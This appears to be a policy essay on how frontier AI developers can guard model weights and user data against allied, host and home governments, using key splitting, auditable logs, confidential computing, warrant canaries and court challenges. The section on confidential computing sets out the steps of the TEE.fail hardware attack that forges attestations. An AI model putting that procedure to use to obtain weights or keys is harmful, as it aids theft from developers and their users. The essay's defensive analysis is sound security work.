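Developers also have a financial reason not to offend Washington. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) describes contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as convenient lifelines for AI companies whose valuations might fall.

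#### The argument that SL5 needs the government

Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, argues that no company will reach SL5 without heavy government involvement. He guesses that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, so a company that paid for it would fall behind competitors that did not. A company also needs a realistic test to know whether its defences are good enough, but commercial testers are less skilled than the best state hackers and cannot legally place a spy on the staff or tamper with another company's software. A data centre also needs armed guards, and hiring laws limit how closely an employer can investigate applicants.

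Other sources go further. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer, and describes growing calls for the government to help secure them. A congressional commission on China has recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The newsletter *Control Plane* quotes Aschenbrenner as saying that, at the very least, "intelligence agencies need to run security for these labs".

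Ladish doesn't want the government to do the job alone. He notes that hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI, and that most of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies. He also worries about a government monopoly on such a powerful technology, and mentions past abuses. He concludes that a partnership is necessary anyway, as long as somebody finds a way to keep the government accountable.

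Companies now receive more modest help. Military investigators say they help companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives say this help is often one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*). The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) argues that changing priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have weakened American counterintelligence. Rosen wants developers to have access to classified threat assessments and government expertise (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

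Some kinds of help give the government much more access than others:

| Help | What the government would gain |
|---|---|
| Warnings about particular spies | Little, apart from knowing who at the company receives them |
| Tests by state hackers | A tested list of ways to break in |
| Vetting of employees | Files on their debts, relationships and foreign contacts |
| Guards and secure buildings | Physical access to the machines |

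Another drawback of vetting is that the files can leak. Ladish recalls that Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel agency, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances describe their private lives. A developer that put all its researchers through the same process would create a similar file on each of them, which a spy could use for blackmail.

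Developers need the state's help, especially to reach the highest levels of security, and probably should accept more of it. But a state that helps a developer can still be a threat to it, so a developer that lets an agency test its defences has added reason to record what the agency learned.

### Few cases are public

The best reason for putting friendly governments low on the list of likely attackers is probably the published evidence, which a planner should normally follow. Security companies and prosecutors have published a great deal of evidence against Chinese hackers and spies, but nobody has published proof that an allied government stole from a frontier AI developer.

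Western security companies, which publish much of the evidence on hacking, are much less likely to expose Western agencies than those of other countries. Governments are among their important customers, many of their analysts used to work for Western agencies, and some companies do not want to disrupt what might be a legitimate operation.

Regin, the malware used in the Belgacom hack, is the clearest example. Several security companies had samples for years before November 2014, when the American company Symantec published a detailed report that did not name a government. Ronald Prins, whose company had helped investigate the hack, told Mashable that the company had kept quiet to avoid interfering with NSA and GCHQ operations. The Finnish company F-Secure said that customers had asked it not to publish.

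Google faced a similar choice more recently. Its researchers found hackers using 11 zero-days over nine months, published the flaws and got them fixed. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that the hackers worked for a Western government and were running a counterterrorism operation. Google protected its users without publishing who the hackers were, so someone counting published cases against friendly states would miss this one.

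Governments also keep quiet about hacking by friendly governments. Canada's signals intelligence agency discovered a hacking operation that it attributed, with moderate certainty, to a French intelligence service. The main targets were in Iran, but the operation also seemed to have targets in Spain, Greece, Norway and Canada's French-language media. The public learned of it in 2014, when Le Monde published slides that Snowden had leaked.

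Companies from rival countries are more willing to publish. The Russian company Kaspersky produced much of the best research on the Equation Group, the hackers whom many researchers link to the NSA. But these companies have their own biases, and many Western readers distrust them. Ladish compares the NSA's leaked target lists with what victims and researchers have disclosed, and most of the targets are missing from those disclosures.

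#### How much does the silence show?

Suppose that each operation against a developer has a 5% chance of becoming public, and that friendly governments have carried out ten. If the operations are independent, the chance that all ten stay hidden is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. Both the 5% and the ten are illustrative, because nobody knows the real numbers. At 5% each, there would have to be 59 operations before the chance of total silence fell below 5%. If each operation had a 20% chance of becoming public, ten would all stay hidden only about 11% of the time, so the result depends heavily on the guess.

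The estimate also assumes that operations become public independently of one another, which is probably wrong. They tend to be exposed many at once, through leaks like Snowden's, or not at all. In the extreme case, where the ten operations could only become public together, with a 5% chance, all of them would stay hidden 95% of the time, and the lack of public cases would be even weaker evidence that none had happened.

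The absence of public cases would still be some evidence, though weak, that friendly governments have not carried out such operations. A planner might start out thinking it equally likely that they have carried out ten operations or none. There would certainly be no public cases if there were no operations, and there would be a 60% chance of no public cases if there were ten. After seeing no public cases, the planner should therefore lower the probability of ten operations from 50% to about 37%.

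The arithmetic cannot show that any operation took place. It applies equally to Portugal, which there is little reason to suspect. The case for worrying about Britain, France or Israel must rest on their abilities, their motives and what they have done to other companies. Frontier AI developers have also been obvious targets for only a few years, and operations can take years to become public. The public learned about GCHQ's attack on Gemalto more than three years after its last dated activity, and journalists needed 50 years to establish who owned Crypto AG.

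### Spending less and writing nothing

A developer has to decide how much money to spend on defending against friendly governments, and separately whether to include them in its threat model. The smaller harm from theft by an ally, the difficulty of stopping a state and the lack of public cases are reasons to spend less. A company that cannot yet stop a competent criminal gang should fix that first, and many of the same measures would also hinder allied spies.

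None of this justifies leaving friendly governments out of an internal document, where including them adds a few pages and takes some staff time. Whether the lawyers or the security team should deal with an order depends on whether the order is lawful, but both need to know what to do when one arrives.

Developers have better reasons for not publishing those pages. An agency might resent being listed alongside China and become less helpful. This fear has some basis, because the Pentagon's case against Anthropic relied partly on how the company had behaved in the press. Publication would also show attackers which methods a developer was watching for. A developer could avoid most of the offence by describing attackers by their powers, for example "an organisation that can legally enter the building", without naming countries.

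Leaving a government out of a security plan can cause trouble even when the government has done nothing wrong. A plan that covered secret orders could have given Yahoo's security team somebody to ask when they found the program scanning customers' email.

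## Defences that do not rest on trusting one government

Some companies and governments have already had to defend themselves against friendly states, most of them after Snowden's leaks in 2013. They rarely had AI in mind, but several of their measures would protect a developer's weights or its users' data. How well these measures work depends heavily on whether the attacker is a foreign intelligence service, a host government or the developer's home government.

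### Google and Microsoft after the leaks

*Google Boosting Encryption Between Data Centers* (Miller, 2013) reported in September that Google was speeding up an existing plan to encrypt the data moving between its data centres. About seven weeks later, the public learned of MUSCULAR, which tapped the cables carrying that data. Reason's *Google Encrypts Data Streams in Slap at NSA* quotes Eric Grosse, a Google security executive, calling it "an arms race" in which government agencies were among the most skilled players. In November, a Google engineer announced that the company now encrypted all the traffic shown in the leaked slides, according to Techdirt's *Pissed Off Google Security Guys Issue FU To NSA*.

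In *Protecting customer data from government snooping*, Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith (2013), promised that the company would encrypt customers' content between data centres by the end of 2014. It would use temporary keys, so that someone who stole a long-term key could not decrypt traffic recorded earlier. It would also let government customers inspect its source code for backdoors. Microsoft had no direct evidence that any government had tapped its lines, but Smith compared government snooping to sophisticated malware and called it potentially an "advanced persistent threat", a term that security specialists usually apply to state hackers.

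Smith wanted governments to use "legal process rather than technological brute force", so he was promising to block taps and hacks and to contest some legal orders, but not to disobey them. Encrypting a cable does not protect messages from an order to hand them over at either end.

### Germany's watch on its allies

Germany extended its counterintelligence to cover allies in July 2014, after the arrest of a BND employee suspected of spying for the Americans. The Irish Times reported that officials had drawn up the plan for a "360-degree view" a year earlier, after the Snowden leaks, but had shelved it for fear of the consequences. The authorities found the suspect through an operation aimed at Russian spying, when they intercepted an email in which he apparently offered his services to Russia as well.

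Officials disagreed about how new the policy was. According to Firstpost, a senior security official said that the domestic intelligence agency had systematically watched only countries of concern, and had looked at EU and NATO allies only when it had a concrete suspicion. The government told parliament that November that it had never excluded any state in principle and had looked in every direction for decades, while setting priorities (Bundestag, *Maßnahmen nach Bekanntwerden eines Spionagevorfalles im Bundesnachrichtendienst*, 2014). Both statements could be true if the policy excluded no state but the agency routinely watched only some. An AI developer could have the same gap if its policy covered "any government" but its analysts studied only China.

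It is hard to tell how much changed. The government refused to describe its new measures in writing, even in a classified document, and instead offered a parliamentary oversight panel an oral briefing. The German Interior Ministry's *Counterintelligence, Economic Security and Security of Classified Material* still says that watching a fixed selection of countries "is not effective". Lower Saxony's state intelligence service, Verfassungsschutz Niedersachsen, also uses the 360-degree label, but its *Spionageabwehr / Proliferation / Cyberabwehr* names Russia, China and Iran as the main sources of espionage.

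European intelligence agencies have recently become more willing to criticise the United States in public. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service (FE), which gave the NSA access to Danish cables, wrote in *Intelligence Outlook 2025* (2025) that the United States uses its economic and technological strength against allies too, and no longer rules out military force against them. Denmark's domestic security service warned that both Russia and the United States might interfere in the March 2026 election, though it named Russia as the main source, according to UNN's *Danish intelligence warns of threat of Russian and US interference*. The Swiss intelligence service, NDB (2025), called it uncertain how far the United States would continue to guarantee Europe's security.

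These statements suggest that European governments fear American pressure or a sudden end to American supplies. None of them is an accusation that American agencies steal from companies. The head of Germany's domestic intelligence agency, Sinan Selen, wants European alternatives to American analysis software, but heise online's *BfV President Cautious on US Software, Urges European Alternatives* noted that no official at the same event publicly questioned the United States as a partner.

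### France's protection from foreign law

France has written protection from allies' laws into SecNumCloud, the standard its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, uses to certify cloud providers. The French government told the Assemblée nationale that certified operators must not be subject to the extraterritorial laws of any country outside the EU. The main worry is the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities demand data from providers under American jurisdiction, wherever the data is stored. The standard also limits non-European ownership of a provider to 24% for any one shareholder and 39% in total.

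A draft of the standard by ANSSI (2021) required providers to list the remaining risks from such foreign laws. An AI developer could ask every company that hosts its models for a similar list. This would take little effort and might show which governments could order a host to give them access to a server.

France has since extended the standard's use. A February 2026 circular from the prime minister repeated that the state must use certified providers for particularly sensitive data, according to Mondaq. Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services* (2026) describes further rules that took effect in April. France has had less success at the EU level, where the draft of an EU-wide certificate dropped the option of requiring immunity from foreign law, according to *Cloud*, a statement by CNIL, the French data protection regulator.

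American critics call the scheme protectionism. ITIF (2021) pointed out that ANSSI had certified only four companies in five years, all of them French. The objection is weaker now, because S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, qualified in December 2025 with a service that runs on Google's cloud technology. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* explains that S3NS controls the data and can read Google's source code. American technology can therefore qualify if a French company operates it.

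SecNumCloud does not protect anyone from the French state. A developer in Paris that used a certified provider would be safer from the US government but just as exposed to its own. An American developer would gain even less, because an American court could order it to retrieve its weights from France.

### Dividing control among several people

A developer can divide control over its weights so that no single person, and ideally no single government, can release them. The usual method is to encrypt the weights and split the key into shares.

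A simple version uses a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, and the developer draws the line y = 3x + 7, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. The developer gives one person the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key, but one person alone learns nothing about it, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. A parabola works the same way but takes three people to recover the key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, and the best ones let the holders approve a release without ever assembling the key in one place.

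Suppose five people hold shares of a key, any three of them can approve a release, and a spy has a 10% chance of corrupting each one. If the chances are independent, the spy has about a 0.9% chance of corrupting at least three, compared with 10% if one person held the key. But if all five live in one country, its government can order three of them to approve a release, or arrest them, as easily as it can one. The developer would therefore want no more than two in any country. It should also avoid relying on countries that are close intelligence partners, since the governments of approvers in San Francisco, London and Sydney already share a great deal of intelligence.

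ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system, does something similar. At least three volunteers from different countries must normally be present before it uses the system's master key. But it keeps the key at two sites that are both in the United States, so the volunteers' nationalities would not stop an American raid.

Another limit of dividing the key is that it protects the weights only while they are encrypted, and the model has to be decrypted somewhere to answer customers. Approvals protect the stored copy and any official transfer, but they do little against someone who can reach the machines running the model.

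#### Logs that outsiders can check

A log of who accessed the weights is more useful if the company cannot secretly rewrite it. To prevent this, each entry includes a fingerprint, a short number computed from the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint, so every later entry stops matching. If auditors in several countries hold copies of the latest fingerprint, the company cannot rebuild the whole chain without one of them noticing. Arranging the fingerprints in a tree lets an auditor confirm that a log of a million entries contains a particular one by checking about 20 fingerprints.

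The auditors have to compare the logs they receive, because the company could show each of them a different one. They also can't see unrecorded events, such as a spy photographing a screen or an engineer following orders to copy the weights by an unlogged route.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple designed a cloud service in 2024 so that its own staff could not read users' requests. When an iPhone needs a larger AI model than it can run itself, it checks which servers are running software listed in a public log and encrypts the request only for those servers. Apple promises in *Private Cloud Compute* to publish every version of that software so that outside researchers can inspect it. The servers have no remote access for administrators and delete each request after answering it.

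The design also makes it hard to single out one user. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and Apple's systems route the request without data that identifies the sender. A government that wanted to read one engineer's questions would have to compromise the service widely or tamper with the engineer's phone.

This protects against a secretly altered model better than any law does, because Apple would have to log software that behaved differently for one person. But Apple may wait up to 90 days after logging a version before publishing the software, so an altered version might work for weeks before anyone could examine it. Apple also writes the software that does the checking on the phone, and a home government could try to make Apple change that software instead.

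Private Cloud Compute protects what users type but not the model, whose weights Apple can still copy. A chatbot developer that adopted the same design would have less user data to surrender but just as much reason to guard its models.

### Confidential computing and a $1,000 attack

Confidential computing is designed to protect data, including weights, while a machine is using it. The processor creates a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read and encrypts that area's memory. It also issues an attestation, a signed record of the software it has loaded, which the developer can check before sending the key that decrypts the weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that this protection also covers Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips and the links between them. A hacked or bribed administrator at the cloud provider should then see only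 encrypted data.

The protection is weaker than it sounds because, as *CloakLM* (2026) points out, the weights are still unencrypted in the AI chip's own memory, where controls limit which programs can read them. Encrypting that memory too would slow the model down every time it used its weights.

In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which defeats the seal on recent Intel and AMD processors. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe roughly these steps for Intel's:

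1. The attacker plugs a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000, partly from second-hand equipment.
2. The attacker changes the operating system so that the interesting data passes through that module.
3. Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. The attacker can therefore compile a dictionary of scrambled values.
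4. While the processor signs an attestation, the attacker looks up what it reads in the dictionary and works out the signing key piece by piece.
5. With that key, the attacker can sign false attestations for an unprotected machine.

Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer while running their program with no protection. A developer fooled this way would send the key to its weights to the attacker.

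The attack takes about three minutes once someone has physical access, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). SecurityWeek explains that two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope, and Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how chipmakers gave up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed and larger protected memory.

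Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only processors known to be in physically secure places. This would protect against a hobbyist tampering with the hardware, but not against an attacking government that controls the secure place.

Apple has since extended its service to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel processors and Nvidia chips and does not rely on confidential computing alone. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, which Apple can add to but not secretly rewrite. The most sensitive parts are also covered by checks that rest on at least two independent suppliers, so a spy who stole one supplier's signing key would still fail the other check. But Apple, Google, Intel and Nvidia are all American, so using several suppliers does not make the service independent of the US government.

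### Contesting orders and warning others

A company can ask a court to cancel an order or the ban on discussing it. Smith promised that Microsoft would challenge gag orders that stopped it from telling business and government customers about demands for their data. Court papers released in 2014 showed that Microsoft had contested a national security letter about one such customer and that the FBI had then withdrawn the letter. A company can go to court even under a disclosure ban, because it needs to tell only its lawyers and the judge. A challenge is less useful when the company must comply before the court rules.

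Such bans limit transparency reports more, because they allow developers to report American national security demands only in broad ranges. A developer could still improve its report by adding a line for the number of demands for weights, source code or altered models. It can probably publish that number as long as it is zero.

#### Warrant canaries

A warrant canary is a regular statement that a company has never received a certain kind of secret order. If an order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer that it received one. This relies on a legal distinction between forbidding a company to speak and forcing it to lie. American courts have not settled whether the government can make a company keep publishing a canary that has become false.

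Apple's first transparency report, in 2013, contained a canary about one section of the Patriot Act. The statement was missing from later reports, and Apple did not explain why. The company might have received an order, or its lawyers might have become nervous about new reporting rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, helped run a website that tracked canaries, but closed it in 2016, partly because changes to them were hard to interpret.

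A warrant canary also works only once. If it covers every secret order, the developer will have to withdraw it after an ordinary request for one suspect's emails, and a later demand for the weights will produce no warning. A developer would do better to publish separate canaries for demands for its weights and demands for altered models.

Other countries restrict canaries more tightly. Australia has made it a crime to reveal that a warrant for a journalist's phone records does or does not exist. In Britain, removing a canary might well count as revealing a technical capability notice without permission.

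#### Testers, courts and legislators

Rules for government testers can prevent a test from becoming a transfer of the model. The developer would run the model on its own machines, let cleared employees supervise, set an end date and record what the testers did. It can enforce these four terms itself. The agreement could also forbid the testing agency from passing flaws in other people's software to offensive hackers, but the developer would have to trust the agency to comply. If officials insist on a copy of the weights, the developer has to trust them to follow almost all of these terms.

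Legislators could require any agency that obtains a model's weights to tell a court or the intelligence committees within, say, seven days. A disclosure ban would not defeat this rule, since judges and committee members can receive secrets. But notice does not guarantee a correction. Senator Ron Wyden knew how the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act and warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to find out. He could not reveal the interpretation, and the public learned of it two years later from Snowden.

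### One model and three attackers

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has a new two-terabyte model. It keeps the main copy in California and runs another in a friendly country, on rented machines that use confidential computing. Three of five approvers must agree to any official transfer. Two of the five are in the United States, and the others are in Japan, Norway and Switzerland. A Swiss auditor holds a copy of the access log. Each site can send out at most one megabyte per second, which is enough for more than 150,000 words of answers.

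Suppose a friendly foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer in California. The engineer cannot approve a transfer alone, so the service would need to corrupt two more people in different countries. Copying the weights through the ordinary connection at full speed would take 23 days, and customers would notice because the model would stop answering. At a tenth of that speed, it would take 231 days, and the developer would have many chances to catch the engineer by checking the log. Nobody could forbid the developer from telling the FBI or the press. The service might sensibly give up on the weights and ask the engineer to describe the training methods instead, which none of these measures would stop.

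**The host government** doesn't need the approvers, because the local machines already have the key. Its technician arrives with a fire inspector, attaches a circuit board to a server and uses it to obtain the key for another machine. The limit on outgoing data doesn't stop the technician from carrying the disks out of the building. Cameras or a tamper switch might reveal the visit, and the developer could then refuse to send that site any more keys. But a careful attack might look like a repair, and the host can order local staff to keep quiet. Keeping the newest weights out of the country is the only measure here that reliably stops the theft.

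**The home government** serves the company with a secret order to hand over the model weights. The approvers in Japan, Norway and Switzerland can refuse, but the company's managers can change the approval rule or tell engineers to copy the weights from the machines in California. A judge can fine the company until it complies. The managers may challenge the order in court first, which could take weeks or fail within a day. The Swiss auditor would see the transfer unless the order also required the company to keep it out of the log.

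| Measure | Foreign service | Host government | Home government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers in several countries | Stops a single recruit | No effect on the local copy | Slows it |
| Limit on outgoing data | Slows the theft a great deal | No effect on stolen hardware | No effect if the company obeys |
| Log with a foreign auditor | Likely to reveal it | May reveal a break in service | Reveals it only if the company logs the transfer |
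| Confidential computing | Stops a corrupt cloud administrator | Slows it | No effect, because the developer has the key |
| Keeping new weights out of the host country | No effect in California | Stops it | No effect |
| Court challenge | Not relevant | Depends on local courts | Slows it and may stop it |
| Canary for weights | Not needed | May reveal an order if local law allows | May reveal the order |
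| Required notice to a committee | Not relevant | Depends on local law | Reveals it to a few people |

### What these defences cost

The most obvious drawback is slower research. If 200 researchers each lost half an hour a day to approvals, the developer would lose 100 hours a day, or the work of about 12 people. It can avoid most of that by requiring approval to move the weights out but not to run experiments on them inside. Having approvers abroad can also delay an urgent transfer, which has to wait if three of them are asleep or ill.

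Agencies that help a developer against China might also take offence. This worry delayed Germany's plan, though German and American intelligence kept cooperating after Germany adopted it. Microsoft called government snooping a threat in 2013 and still won a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion in 2019, though the Pentagon cancelled it after a long legal dispute. Anthropic's treatment in 2026 suggests that developers now have less room to disagree in public. European agencies have good reason to value the partnership too. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Assessment of the threat from Russia* (2026) warns of a low but growing risk that Russia will attack a NATO country, and intelligence from allies would matter a great deal if it did.

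The most serious objection to these defences is that a company should not be able to resist a democratic government. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. If a developer protected a model so well that no court could reach it, the company's leaders would control a dangerous technology with no outside check. Requiring approval from people abroad makes this worse in one respect, because it gives those few people, and perhaps the governments that can pressure them, a veto over American law.

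This is a strong argument against a permanent veto but a much weaker one against delay. A democracy loses little by making an agency convince a judge before it copies a model, except in a real emergency, which a law could provide for separately. Smith similarly wrote that courts, not "technological might", should decide questions about government access.

A developer's contracts with its approvers could require them to approve any transfer that a court had ordered after hearing the company's objections, and allow them to refuse all others. Congress could give every developer the same protection by requiring agencies to obtain such an order before they take a model's weights. Small companies could then get a hearing without paying lawyers and approvers in four countries.
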